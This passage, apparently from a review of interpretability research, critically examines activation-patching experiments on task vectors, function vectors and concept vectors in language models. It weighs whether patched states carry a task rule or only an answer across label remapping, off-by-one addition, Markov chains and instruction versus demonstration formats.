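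Both arguments weaken if the two tasks tend to agree. Suppose A and B give the same label to a share $c$ of sentence pairs. With balanced labels, a copied query produces a flip rate of $c$, and a transferred task produces $1-c$. At $c = 0.7$, copying the query alone would flip 70% of outputs. This is a concern for word overlap and negation, which Tao and colleagues chose because models may use them as shortcuts for judging entailment. They don't report how often the tasks agree. There is less reason to expect agreement between entailment and the origin of a text, so the government tasks are the better test.

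Those tasks also avoid a problem with low accuracy. The experiment scores a patch against the source run's actual output, even when that output is wrong. If Gemma-7B ignored the negation task and judged entailment in both prompts, the patch would flip its outputs much as in the baseline and would count as a success. Its 59% accuracy on negation hardly rules this out. Llama 3.1 70B, by contrast, distinguished government text from telephone recordings 99% of the time, so it must have been doing the alternative task in the source run.

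On these tasks, the patched state seems to carry both the source's rule and something specific to the source's query. This doesn't show that the model has already combined them, because later layers could also produce $A(s)$ from a state that holds "is this government text?" and a description of the sentences as separate items. Tao and colleagues treat the experiment as weaker than label remapping, partly because it is hard to control everything that changes when the source prompt teaches another task.

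Sorting the kept trials by whether the tasks give the same answer to the target's query would make the result more precise with almost no extra work. Flips in the "answer only" trials would suggest that the answer was transferred, and extra flips in the "either" trials would show that the rule was transferred in some of them. Testing directly for task transfer would require adding back the trials in which $A(s) = B(t)$ and $A(t)$ differs from both.

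### Off-by-one addition

A larger set of labels reduces the need for this sorting. With $k$ equally likely labels and independent predictions, $B(t)$, $A(t)$ and $A(s)$ all differ in a share

$$\frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{k^2}$$

of trials. The share is zero for two labels, 37.5% for four and 72% for ten.

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) built an alternative task from addition in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*. One prompt shows ordinary addition, such as "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=", and the other shows off-by-one addition, "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=". Both prompts have the same inputs, but the different rule changes the final answer from 6 to 7. All six models tested could learn the off-by-one rule from demonstrations, and Llama 3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations. In this evaluation, the correct answer never appeared among the demonstrations' answers, so the models couldn't copy it.

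To find the components responsible in Gemma 2 9B, Ye and colleagues used path patching, a version of patching in which a change to one component reaches only selected later components. They ran the off-by-one prompt, inserted activations from the ordinary prompt and measured how far the preference for 7 moved back towards 6. Write $F$ for the score the model gives to 6 minus its score for 7. The effect is then

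$$\Delta = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{off-by-one}}}{F_{\text{off-by-one}} - F_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

This is zero if the patch changes nothing and −100% if it fully restores ordinary addition. For instance, if $F$ is −4 in the off-by-one run, 6 in the ordinary run and −1.3 after the patch, the effect is 2.7/−10, or −27%, which is the effect measured for the most prominent head, in layer 39.

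They then replaced the outputs of six heads together, using prompts with 16 demonstrations. Before the patch, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. Afterwards it got none right and answered all of them by ordinary addition. Replacing six random heads made little difference. No difference in vocabulary, topic or query can explain the result.

But it doesn't separate task transfer from answer transfer. The two prompts end in the same query, so $s = t$ and $A(s) = A(t)$. A patch that carried the answer "6" and one that carried the rule "add normally" would have the same effect. The patch might also carry neither and just remove the "+1", leaving the model to add normally.

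Using different queries in the source and target prompts would have separated these possibilities, since ten digits are enough to give each outcome a different answer. For example, the source prompt could demonstrate off-by-one addition and end in "3+4=", while the target demonstrates ordinary addition and ends in "2+3=". An output of 5 would then mean that the intervention had no effect, 6 that the task moved, 7 that the query moved, and 8 that the answer moved.

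In another follow-up, Ye and colleagues added the heads' outputs to prompts such as "2=2, 3=", which the model would normally complete by repeating the number, and measured the change in every digit's score for each query from 0 to 9. The "+1" rule should favour 4 after 3 and 8 after 7, while a stored answer should favour the same digit for every query, as long as the added outputs don't come from prompts with the matching answer. The combined outputs of nine heads, the original six and three weaker ones, followed the rule's pattern. Single heads produced only parts of it. One raised the score of the next digit, one raised the scores of all digits above the query, and others lowered the score of the query or the digit before it.

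This is good evidence for a task-level component, although that component differs from the task vectors of earlier sections. The six heads attend from the final equals sign to the answers in the demonstrations. Ye and colleagues propose that the model computes the ordinary sum in each demonstration, and that other heads then record at the answer token how the given answer differs from that sum. The six heads would then retrieve this difference and apply it to the new sum. If so, the information is located at the demonstrations, as the demonstration-level view holds, but it is a rule rather than the content of any one example.

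The order of computation also complicates the staged account, in which the model first identifies the rule and then computes the answer. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the corresponding heads lie in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues found in that model all lie before layer 20. The late heads seem to modify a sum that the model has already computed. A middle-layer state might therefore hold the ordinary sum before the model applies the rest of the rule, and a patch at that layer could move a provisional answer that the model would never have output.

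The same six heads of Gemma also matter for other pairs of tasks. Ye and colleagues tested adding two instead of one, shifting the letter of a multiple-choice answer, a cipher that moves each letter two places along the alphabet, and addition in base 8. In every case, replacing the heads' outputs with those from the ordinary task lowered accuracy on the shifted task and raised it on the ordinary one. The model still gave some shifted answers on the cipher and the multiple-choice questions, so other components must contribute there.

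Base 8 addition also shows why it matters to check where two tasks give the same answer. The sum 60+16 is 76 in both base 8 and base 10, so a model that still adds in base 10 gets it right. The answers differ only when the units carry in base 8. For example, 25+16 is 43 in base 8 but 41 in base 10, and 13+35 is 50 instead of 48. Gemma was right on 93% of the sums without a carry, but on only 14% and 16% of the two kinds of sum where the answers differ. Overall accuracy would mostly have measured how often the two tasks agreed.

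### Crossing two Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* avoids the shortage of labels by scoring the model's probabilities for every possible next state. It trains a small transformer on sequences drawn from ten states, and each task is a Markov chain with its own transition probabilities. All the chains use the same ten states, so a patch between them can't succeed by transferring the vocabulary.

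The researchers took the task vector $\varphi$, the output of the second attention layer, from a run on one chain and inserted it at every position into a run on another. They then compared the network's predictions with those of four ideal predictors, one for each combination of which sequence supplies the chain and which supplies the current state. With A as the source sequence and B as the target, the four predictors correspond to the outcomes of the capitals experiment.

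| Predictor | Chain inferred from | Current state taken from | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BB | target | target | The patch had no effect |
| AB | source | target | The task moved |
| AA | source | source | The whole prediction moved |
| BA | target | source | The current state moved |

For a predictor with probabilities $\hat{\pi}$, a network with probabilities $\hat{\pi}_\theta$ and a uniform guess $u$, the similarity score is

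$$\exp\left(-\frac{D(\hat{\pi}\,\Vert\,\hat{\pi}_\theta)}{D(\hat{\pi}\,\Vert\,u)}\right)$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A perfect match scores 1, and a network that does no better than a uniform guess scores $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The score doesn't require the predictors to favour different states in each trial, because two predictors with the same favourite can still assign it different probabilities.

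In a network trained on 128 chains, the patched predictions combined the source's chain with the target's current state, as task transfer predicts. One sentence in the appendix gives the predictors' letters in the opposite order, which would mean that the patch transferred the current state instead of the chain. This looks like a slip, since the main text and the appendix's conclusion both describe a transfer of the chain. A similar patch also worked in a simpler version of the memorising circuit that identifies a chain only by how often each state occurs.

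The Markov experiment has a cleaner design than the language-model experiments, but the network's structure makes the result easier to obtain. The current state reaches the output mainly by another route, so the patched layer could carry a task but was unlikely to carry an answer. Patching the whole residual stream, as Tao and colleagues did, moves everything at that position. The Markov experiment shows how to recognise a task vector, but not how often a language model's last token carries one.

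The vector might list the chain's transition probabilities, or it might only indicate which of the memorised chains is present. To test this, the researchers trained linear decoders for each kind of information and compared them with decoders applied to vectors built for the opposite purpose. The decoders recovered the chain's identity better from the network's vectors than from the comparison vectors when the number of chains was small enough, but they never recovered the transition statistics better. The vector thus works more like a label for a stored rule than a description of it. It still counts as task-level because it gives the right prediction for any current state, but only while the rest of the network has the rule in its weights.

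### Categories and name–item pairs

Kim uses separate patches for the task and the instance, which Kim calls Task Schema (such as the knowledge that names go with sports) and Binding (such as the knowledge that Tim goes with basketball). Kim claims a double dissociation between them, meaning that one intervention changes Task Schema and spares Binding, while another does the reverse.

The two patches described in the first section replace different components. The category patch copies the outputs of late MLP layers from a food prompt into a sport prompt. The pair patch goes from the prompt that links Tim to basketball into the one that links him to tennis, and it replaces the whole residual stream after layer 22 of OPT-1.3B, which has 24 layers. Showing a double dissociation requires both measures for both patches, but Kim reports only one measure for each.

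| Patched component | Category changed | Pair changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late MLP outputs | 100% | not reported |
| Residual stream after layer 22 | not reported | 62% |

The two components aren't separate pathways either. The residual stream is a running sum, so in the notation of the first section, its value at the last token after layer 22 is

$$z^{22} = z^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{22}\left(a^l + m^l\right)$$

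The terms $m^l$ are the MLP outputs, and they include most of the outputs that the category patch replaces. If those outputs carry the category, the residual patch must carry it too. The residual patch also comes so late in the network that it nearly replaces the output word itself, so a high rate of "basketball" would be unsurprising and wouldn't reveal a special mechanism for pairs.

The two patches differ in their scoring as well as their components. The category patch succeeds if it raises the total probability of 50 food words, whereas the pair patch has to make one particular word the most likely output. A patch that raised "pizza" from 1% to 20% but left "tennis" on top at 40% would count as a success on the category measure and a failure on the pair measure, even though it made one specific answer much more likely. The difference between 100% and 62% could therefore come entirely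 from the scoring.

Kim's main comparison has the same weakness. Averaged over eight models, patches from another prompt of the same category preserved 113.8% of the effect of the demonstrations, slightly strengthening it, while patches from a different category preserved 0.9%. Kim infers that the late MLPs encode "this is a name→sport task". But another sports prompt also has a sport as its answer, and since no rule determines which sport goes with which name, a patch could transfer at most a preference for sports. A state that specifies only the category of the output is not a task-level representation, which has to yield the right output for any query.

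An experiment in the appendix better supports the task-level part of the claim, because it measures the probability of the correct answer. Kim took late MLP outputs from Llama 2 7B on prompts that pair animals with their sounds, and added them to the model's activations on zero-shot prompts. The probability of the correct sound rose from 0.3% to 68.5%. A random vector of the same size raised it only to 2.4%, and the output from an unrelated task hardly changed it. One stored sound couldn't be correct for many different animals, so the vector probably carries something more general.

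Kim presents part of this experiment as arithmetic on tasks. The calculation starts with the vector for a letter-to-number task, $A$, and adds the difference between the animal vector $B_1$ and $A$. But $A + (B_1 - A)$ equals $B_1$, so the result is just the animal vector. The test does show that two vectors from separate sets of four demonstrations work about equally well, at 68.5% and 66.1%, which is modest evidence that the vector doesn't depend on the particular examples.

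The evidence for a separate binding mechanism is weaker. In 24 test pairs, Kim found only 11 cases where the model failed to produce the right item from the demonstrations. In eight of them, it gave another demonstration's answer, which suggests that it consulted individual demonstrations and sometimes chose the wrong one. The preprint is also inconsistent about prior knowledge. In one passage, success is 83.3% for answers the model already favoured and 41.7% for those it did not, while another passage reverses the figures. The explanation of why 38% of the pair patches fail depends on which version is correct.

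Because of these problems, the results don't establish the dissociation, although the two kinds of information may still be separable. Applying the MLP patch to the two Tim prompts would test half of the claim. If the output stayed "tennis" while the same patch still changed the category between food and sport prompts, the late MLPs would carry the category without the pair. The other half requires a component whose patch changes "tennis" to "basketball" but leaves the category unchanged when the source prompt is about food. The full residual stream is a poor candidate because it contains the MLP outputs.

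## Instructions and formats: whether the same task gives the same state

One way to test whether a model represents the task itself is to keep the rule fixed and change how the prompt conveys it. For example, a prompt can convey the country-to-capital rule through demonstrations, through the instruction "Map country names to their capitals", or through multiple-choice questions that ask for the letter beside the right city. If the model represents the task itself, these prompts should produce interchangeable states, so patching a state from one format into another should make the model apply the same rule to the new query.

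Two vectors can point in different directions and come from different attention heads but still be interchangeable, if they have the same effect on later layers. A task-level representation is defined only by that effect. However, much of the evidence on formats compares the vectors or heads themselves, which is easier than comparing their effects.

### What an instruction template changes

An instruction template is a fixed wording that states the task, with or without demonstrations. Used alone, it states the rule without giving any instance. After "Map country names to their capitals. France →", the last token's state can't contain a demonstration pair such as Spain and Madrid, because the prompt has none. If patching that state into a run on Japan gives "Tokyo", a copied demonstration can't explain the result.

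However, the instruction also introduces other differences. The prompt now contains the word "capitals", so the patch may carry only that word, from which later layers infer the rule. The prompt is also longer, so the query comes later and the attention heads have more text to attend to. If the instruction lists the permitted answers, a patch might succeed by conveying the labels instead of the rule. If the target prompt contains an instruction, the patch may only strengthen the rule stated there, which is also the problem with Nadaf's templates.

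Demonstrations convey details that instructions tend to omit. Luo and colleagues note that capitalisation is difficult to specify in an instruction but obvious from a few examples. Two prompts meant to specify the same task may therefore specify slightly different ones, so a difference between their states need not mean that the model represents the rule differently.

### Templates in the label-remapping and alternative-task experiments

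Tao and colleagues used base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. In the label-remapping experiment, they deliberately left out instructions and explicit hints about the labels. Their simplest template was "Sentence 1: ... Sentence 2: ..." with the answer on the next line. They started with 16 demonstrations, moved to 32 if accuracy was below 70%, and then tried other templates, which added "Label:" or a word that hints at the task, such as "Topic:".

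Small changes of this kind had large and inconsistent effects. The table gives Gemma-7B's accuracy on RTE, one of the sentence-pair datasets.

| Label words | No cue, 16 demonstrations | No cue, 32 demonstrations | "Label:" added, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| true/false | 80.7% | 78.6% | 81.9% |
| yes/no | 83.8% | 79.5% | 74.5% |
| cat/dog | 57.4% | 62.1% | 75.9% |
| foo/bar | 77.7% | 76.1% | 63.3% |

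The word "Label:" gives no information about the task, yet it raised accuracy by 18 points with cat/dog and lowered it by 14 with foo/bar. Llama 3.1 70B often gave degenerate output unless the prompt ended with a line break. This sensitivity to format matters for patching because the patch goes into the last token, which is a line break in one template and a colon in another.

The layer at which the answer state formed varied less than accuracy did. In Gemma-7B, patching began to flip answers at the same layer on four datasets with four different templates. But the source and target prompts always shared a template, so the experiment doesn't show that an answer state formed under one template would work under another.

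In the alternative-task experiment, the instructions before every example state the rule and assign the labels, as in "Please answer with 'true' for government and 'false' for fiction". The source and target prompts therefore have the same sentences and labels but differ in many repeated words. These differences don't explain the flips, because a bias towards words such as "government" couldn't by itself choose between "true" and "false". But combining the results of the two experiments assumes that the same layers serve the same function with and without instructions.

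The baselines, in which both prompts ask about entailment and use true/false labels, offer a partial check. In three of the models, patching took effect from the same layer with and without instructions. In Mistral-7B, it took effect two layers later with instructions. Testing whether the states themselves are interchangeable would require patching from a prompt with instructions into one without them.

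### Building a function vector from an instruction

Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison of the two ways of prompting in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* They extended function vectors from demonstrations to instructions. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the attention heads with the largest causal effect. The researchers tested 12 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 50 of the tasks that Todd and colleagues had used.

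To avoid writing the instructions themselves, they showed demonstrations of each task to the much larger Llama 3.1 405B and asked it to work out the task and write ten instructions for a smaller model. They repeated this 20 times per task, once asking for at most ten words and once with no limit, and kept the five instructions that gave each model the highest accuracy. For capitals, the results included "Map country names to their capitals" and "Identify the administrative center". Some instructions were wrong. For the task of picking out the word in a list that names a concept rather than an object, they included "Select the word that is not a noun" and a request for the verb. Keeping only the five best reduces this problem, but an instruction and a set of demonstrations may still not specify exactly the same rule.

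An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues also needed a new baseline for finding the relevant heads. They replaced the instruction with three kinds of uninformative text of similar length and probability. For the antonym instruction "Create an opposing term", examples are:

- a string of tokens sampled from the model, such as "cabbage(path_info ===";
- a fragment of Wikipedia, such as "The adult cattle egret";
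- an instruction for another task, such as "Provide the plural version".

The first two baselines contain no sign of any task, while the third indicates a task, but the wrong one. A head that only detects the presence of an instruction could score well against the first two and poorly against the third. Davidson and colleagues averaged the scores across baselines because the top heads differed little overall, though they report that one baseline gave somewhat different heads from the other two. Shuffled demonstrations are closer to the third baseline because they still look like a task, so part of any difference between instruction heads and demonstration heads could come from the baselines.

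Adding an instruction function vector to prompts with no instruction or demonstrations raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. The study's four main models reached 71% to 85% when given the instructions. The vector was least effective in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, partly because it was added at a fixed depth, a third of the way through the layers, which suited that model badly.

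Instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. In the OLMo 2 family, which includes a released model from each training stage, the vectors improved with supervised fine-tuning and again with preference optimisation, but barely changed with the final reinforcement learning. Davidson and colleagues conclude that learning from demonstrations is more basic to language models than following instructions. But the OLMo 2 base model answered 82% of queries correctly with its five best instructions, compared with 73% with ten demonstrations, so it could evidently use the instructions, although the extracted vector captured less of what it did with them. Vectors from post-trained models also worked well in three of the base models, so the later layers of those base models could apply a task state that the models didn't readily form themselves.

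### How much the two kinds of vector share

Davidson and colleagues compared the 20 heads with the largest effects for demonstrations with the 20 for instructions. The two sets shared seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B, with the same counts in the base and post-trained versions. This overlap is small, as they stress, but it is roughly ten times what chance would give, so the mechanisms are partly shared. Two random sets of 20 would have about 0.6 heads in common among the 672 in Llama 3.2 3B, and about 0.4 among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B.

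Davidson and colleagues then built mixed vectors, using one kind of prompt to choose the heads and the other to supply their average outputs. These worked less well than ordinary vectors. In most tests, accuracy fell less when the heads came from instructions and the outputs from demonstrations than the other way around. Using heads with no special relation to either kind of prompt left accuracy at or below the level without a vector, so the choice of heads mattered. The researchers infer that instructions rely on heads with a minor role in learning from demonstrations, while the main demonstration heads are less useful for instructions.

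That inference is less certain than the accuracy results, because demonstrations might produce head outputs that carry more information about the task, whichever heads they come from. The paper also supports the asymmetry with the average causal effect of each set of heads, given below in percentage points of probability.

| Model | Demonstration prompts, demonstration heads | Demonstration prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, instruction heads | Instruction prompts, demonstration heads |
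|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

Demonstration heads transfer better than instruction heads when each is measured against the heads chosen for the same prompts. Instruction heads achieve 16% to 25% of the effect on demonstration prompts, and demonstration heads achieve 28% to 50% on instruction prompts. This reverses the asymmetry that Davidson and colleagues find by comparing the two "borrowed" columns, where 0.29 is larger than 0.18 in the first row. Their comparison doesn't adjust for the top heads' much larger effects on demonstration prompts in general.

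Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. In every main model except the base Llama 3.1 8B, this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, which they take as a sign that the vectors contain complementary information. As a control, they added the same vector twice. In some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both, so part of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention. The control matched the pair less often when they tested each vector in the other's setting or chose the best layer for each model. Even if adding both vectors beat the control, that would not show that they represent different rules, because two imperfect estimates of one rule should also work better together than either does alone.

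Instruction vectors and demonstration vectors each worked less well in the other's test, and instruction vectors did particularly badly on ten-demonstration prompts with shuffled labels. Those prompts favour demonstration vectors, because Davidson and colleagues chose the heads for these vectors by their ability to restore the right answer on that same kind of prompt.

They tested only function vectors and say they cannot rule out a common representation. They also left out six tasks, including sentiment and news topics, because the generated instructions often failed to specify the answer format. Tao and colleagues' evidence for an answer state comes from tasks of this kind, so the comparison provides little evidence about those tasks.

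### Function vectors and concept vectors

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept demonstrations in every prompt and varied their format. They used seven relations, which they call concepts: antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tense and plurals. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended in English, open-ended in French or Spanish, and multiple choice in English, with four options and a letter as the answer. They tested the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5.

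They chose one set of heads for function vectors by causal effect, averaged over all the formats. They chose another set by representational similarity analysis, which tests whether a head's outputs group by concept. Write $a_i$ for the head's output on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ for the concept that the prompt teaches. The head's score is

$$\rho\big(\cos(a_i,a_j),\ \mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\big)$$

calculated over all pairs of prompts. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles, and the second term is 1 if the prompts share a concept and 0 otherwise. A high rank correlation $\rho$ means that the head responds similarly to antonym prompts in English, French and multiple choice, and differently to plurals. The sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs is a concept vector.

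Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. Within a type of format, function vectors for different concepts were very similar, with an average cosine of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. Concept vectors grouped by concept, though they still varied somewhat with the format. The top five heads chosen by the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models, and the top twenty shared at most four. Longer lists overlapped more, with 28 of the top 100 heads shared in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 10 expected by chance. But very few heads have a measurable causal effect, so the longer lists include many that hardly influence the answer.

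Opiełka and colleagues compared how the vectors steer a model by using prompts with two conflicting tasks. Each prompt gave three examples of one concept, then two of English-to-French translation, and then a query. The model usually continued with translation, and the added vector was meant to restore the first concept. For the query "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French word "salé" a probability of 49% and the antonym "sweet" 2%. The table shows the word or word piece whose probability rose most after adding an antonym vector from each format.

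| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | sweet, +56 points | sweet, +49 points |
| Open-ended French | su (as in "sucré"), +31 points | sweet, +54 points |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 points | sweet, +35 points |

The function vector transferred the format as well as the relation. From French prompts it promoted French words for "sweet", including "doux" (+27 points for its first piece), and from multiple-choice prompts it promoted the bracket that comes before an answer letter. The concept vector promoted "sweet" each time. Across the other concepts too, concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when they differed. The example is favourable because Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to choose the number of heads and the intervention strength.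 They also inserted the vectors at 10 to 15 times their original strength.

In a more revealing version of the test, the prompts gave Spanish antonyms, then Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors from English antonym prompts promoted the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" for "vivo". The relation came from the source prompts and the language from the target prompts, as one would expect if the vectors encode a rule that doesn't specify the wording.

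But concept vectors had little effect on prompts that contained no examples of the task. They could strengthen a concept already present in the prompt but not introduce one. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept heads may detect a relation while the function-vector heads apply it, or that the concept heads may form a backup route that the model does not use for ordinary answers.

The original causal test patched each head's output between prompts of the same format, which could have favoured heads tied to that format. Opiełka and colleagues therefore repeated the test in Llama 3.1 70B, patching outputs from normal prompts into prompts that used a different format and whose demonstrations no longer followed the rule. The effect in the table is the average increase in the probability of the correct answer.

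| Source | Target | Largest effect of any head | Function-vector heads in top 5 | Concept heads in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | English | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| English | French | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | French | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |
| English | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| French | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |

No concept head reached the top five, even though heads whose output stays the same across formats should do well on this test. This is the best evidence that the most format-independent heads don't drive the answers. The table also complicates the claim about function vectors. Function vectors from the two formats are almost at right angles, yet one head's output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct English answer by 23 points, so it evidently carried something the open-ended run could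 use. The steering test may have hidden this because it added the vectors at many times their normal strength, which also amplified the bracket.

Transfer in the other direction almost entirely failed. Opiełka and colleagues point out that multiple choice also requires the model to compare the options and select a letter. A state that specifies "give the opposite" might not make the model do this.

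### A task vector shared by text and images

Luo and colleagues claim the opposite for vision-language models, that examples and instructions, in text or images, lead to a shared task vector. Their six tasks include country to capital, animal to Latin name and food to colour, and each has a text instruction, a set of text examples and a set of image examples. In a plot of the last-token states at one intermediate layer, states for the same task lie close together whichever form the prompt took.

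The causal test takes the state at the last delimiter after five text examples and patches it into a run that contains only an image, such as one that represents a country. The table compares this with putting the examples in the prompt. LLaVA cannot learn from several images in one prompt, so the table has no image results for it.

| Model | Text examples in prompt | Text examples, patched | Image examples in prompt | Image examples, patched |
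|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

Without task information, accuracy was at most 1%. The patched text vector did better than the image examples, which suggests that the models form a usable state from text but fail to apply it when an image follows. A state specific to text is very unlikely to have produced these results. A state based on a particular demonstration is also unlikely, because the patched run contains a new query in another medium.

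Luo and colleagues also derived vectors from instructions alone, with prompts such as "The capital city of the country:". Averaging an instruction vector with an example vector reduced the number of examples needed. Davidson and colleagues likewise found that the two kinds of vector work well together. These results suggest that their forms are compatible enough for later layers to use both.

Two differences in method could explain much of the disagreement with Opiełka and colleagues. First, Luo and colleagues patched the whole residual stream, which includes the outputs of function-vector heads, concept heads and everything else up to the patched layer. Second, their formats change how the prompt presents the task but not the required answer, which is a short English or Latin text whether the prompt uses an instruction or pictures. Opiełka and colleagues' formats change the answer, from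 "sweet" to "doux" or to a letter. Cheng and Zhang, who patched whole sets of demonstrations, likewise found no transfer between versions of a task with different output formats.

Opiełka and colleagues also tried multiple-choice prompts that asked for the chosen word instead of its letter, and the function vectors still grouped by format. The form of the answer therefore doesn't fully explain the grouping, and the presence of a list of options seems to matter too.

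### The state at the end of an instruction

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the task earlier in the prompt. They put an instruction before the query, such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym", and took the residual stream at the instruction's final punctuation mark. The query comes after that point and the prompt has no demonstrations, so the state can't contain the answer or a worked example. It could still record the instruction's words instead of a rule.

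The experiments used the 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, both as base models and at two stages of post-training. In each of two pairs of tasks, both tasks used the same queries. For adjectives, the instruction asked for the antonym or the comparative, and for animals it asked for the typical colour or whether the animal can fly. The target prompt had a meaningless filler token in place of the instruction, and the patch replaced that token's state with the saved state at one or more layers. Patching improved the rank of the correct answer, so information about the task was present at that position before the query.

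The improvement was greatest when they patched certain pairs of layers together. On the flying question, layers 3 and 7 did far more in combination than the sum of their separate effects. If $f$ is the effect of a patch and $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the states at two layers, then

$$f(x_i \cup x_j) \geq f(x_i) + f(x_j)$$

Bigoulaeva and colleagues call these states superadditive. The main measure, the reciprocal of the correct answer's rank, makes this result more likely than it may seem. A move from rank 100 to rank 10 adds 0.09, while a move from 10 to 1 adds 0.9, so two tenfold improvements in rank can look superadditive. But the 7B models showed the same pattern in the answer's raw score, where this explanation doesn't apply.

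In a separate test with 200 paraphrases of each instruction in the shared-query pairs, a linear probe identified the task from the state more than 98% of the time, even in the base models. However, paraphrases of one instruction also tend to share words, which could help the probe. Bigoulaeva and colleagues then traced the strongest routes from the instruction's last token to the answer. Different instructions used similar heads in the early layers and different heads later, so they describe the vectors as "circuit selectors" that direct the query to the right computation. The tracing involved no intervention, so the evidence for this description is weaker than the patching evidence that the state exists.

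Their main experiments compare instructions only with each other, so they do not show that instructions and demonstrations produce a common state. But they raise a problem for studies that rank heads one at a time. If parts of an instruction's representation work only together, each part will seem unimportant when tested alone. This could help explain why Davidson and colleagues found weaker, more diffuse effects for instruction heads, and perhaps why the concept heads had no effect when Opiełka and colleagues patched them one at a time. Neither explanation has direct support yet, because the superadditivity was between layers of the residual stream, not between heads.

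### Whether different heads or low similarity rule out a shared state

Knowing which head wrote to the residual stream doesn't show what it wrote, and two different heads can write the same thing. Instructions and demonstrations should therefore be expected to use some different heads even if they lead to the same final state, because heads must gather information from several input-output pairs to learn the task from demonstrations, whereas an instruction states the rule in one place. In Davidson and colleagues' results, the heads common to both kinds of prompt tended to be in later layers, where their outputs were also more alike. This is consistent with separate routes leading to a common state, though similar outputs from a few heads are far from proof.

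Cosine similarity has a different weakness. It compares entire vectors, so a large component that has nothing to do with the rule can hide a small one that specifies it. Suppose that each function vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a rule part of length 1, and that different formats and different rules are all at right angles. The squared length of each vector is $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$, which gives

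$$\cos(\text{same rule, different format}) = \frac{1}{10}, \qquad \cos(\text{different rule, same format}) = \frac{9}{10}$$

These invented numbers resemble the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, where vectors were nearly at right angles across formats and had an average similarity of 0.90 within a format. Yet in the example the rule part is the same in every format. Opiełka and colleagues argue that a shared linear representation should show up in the cosine, and they found near-right angles even for the three heads that ranked in the top ten for all formats. But those heads' vectors could also share a rule part and still be nearly at right angles. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing concepts would be a better test, since in the example it removes the format part and leaves the rule.

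High similarity can mislead in the same way. Luo and colleagues compared task vectors from a language model and the vision-language model built on it. The cosine similarity was 0.89 to 0.95 for the same text examples, but it was still 0.58 for vectors that didn't match. A similarity of 0.6 would therefore be weak evidence of a shared task in their models, while 0.1 between two formats could be meaningful in the models Opiełka and colleagues studied.

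Failures to transfer are better evidence against a shared state than either measure. The clearest failures are that instruction vectors did poorly on shuffled demonstrations and open-ended outputs did poorly on multiple-choice prompts. Both count against a single state that works unchanged in every format, but the first test favoured the other kind of vector and the second required extra steps. Transfers from text to images and from multiple choice to open-ended English succeeded, which shows that at least part of the state works across formats.

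The France and Japan prompts could provide a more direct test. The source prompt would be "Map country names to their capitals. France →", and the target prompt would keep its language demonstrations and end with Japan. If patching in the whole last-token state from the instruction prompt produced "Tokyo" as often as patching in the state from capital demonstrations does, the two states would be interchangeable for that task, even if their heads or directions differed.

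## What a successful or failed patch shows

If patching in the state from the capitals instruction made the model answer "Tokyo", that state would be enough to set the task for Japan. But the model might not need that state in an ordinary run, and the state might hold more than the rule. If the model answered "Japanese" instead, the result would be even harder to interpret, because a patch can fail even when the model does represent the task.

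### Information that is present but does not transfer

A state can contain information about a task without making the model perform that task when copied into another run. Li and colleagues studied this in Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Every prompt had "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each output, so the formatting tokens were identical across tasks. Classifiers could identify the task from the state at almost every formatting token. But when the researchers copied each state onto the matching token in a zero-shot prompt, only the state from the colon before the answer reliably restored the task. States from "Q", the colon after it, the line break and "A" gave almost zero accuracy on most tasks, even when the researchers searched for the best layer separately for each token.

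Differences in vocabulary may explain part of the classifiers' success, but accuracy stayed high on nine list tasks that share their vocabulary, such as picking the first word or reversing the list. Classifiers trained only on the other formatting tokens also worked at the final colon, where they were always right on tasks with a single answer and 75% to 81% right on list operations (guessing would give 3% to 6%). The final colon therefore seems to carry the same signal as the other tokens, plus something that later layers can use.

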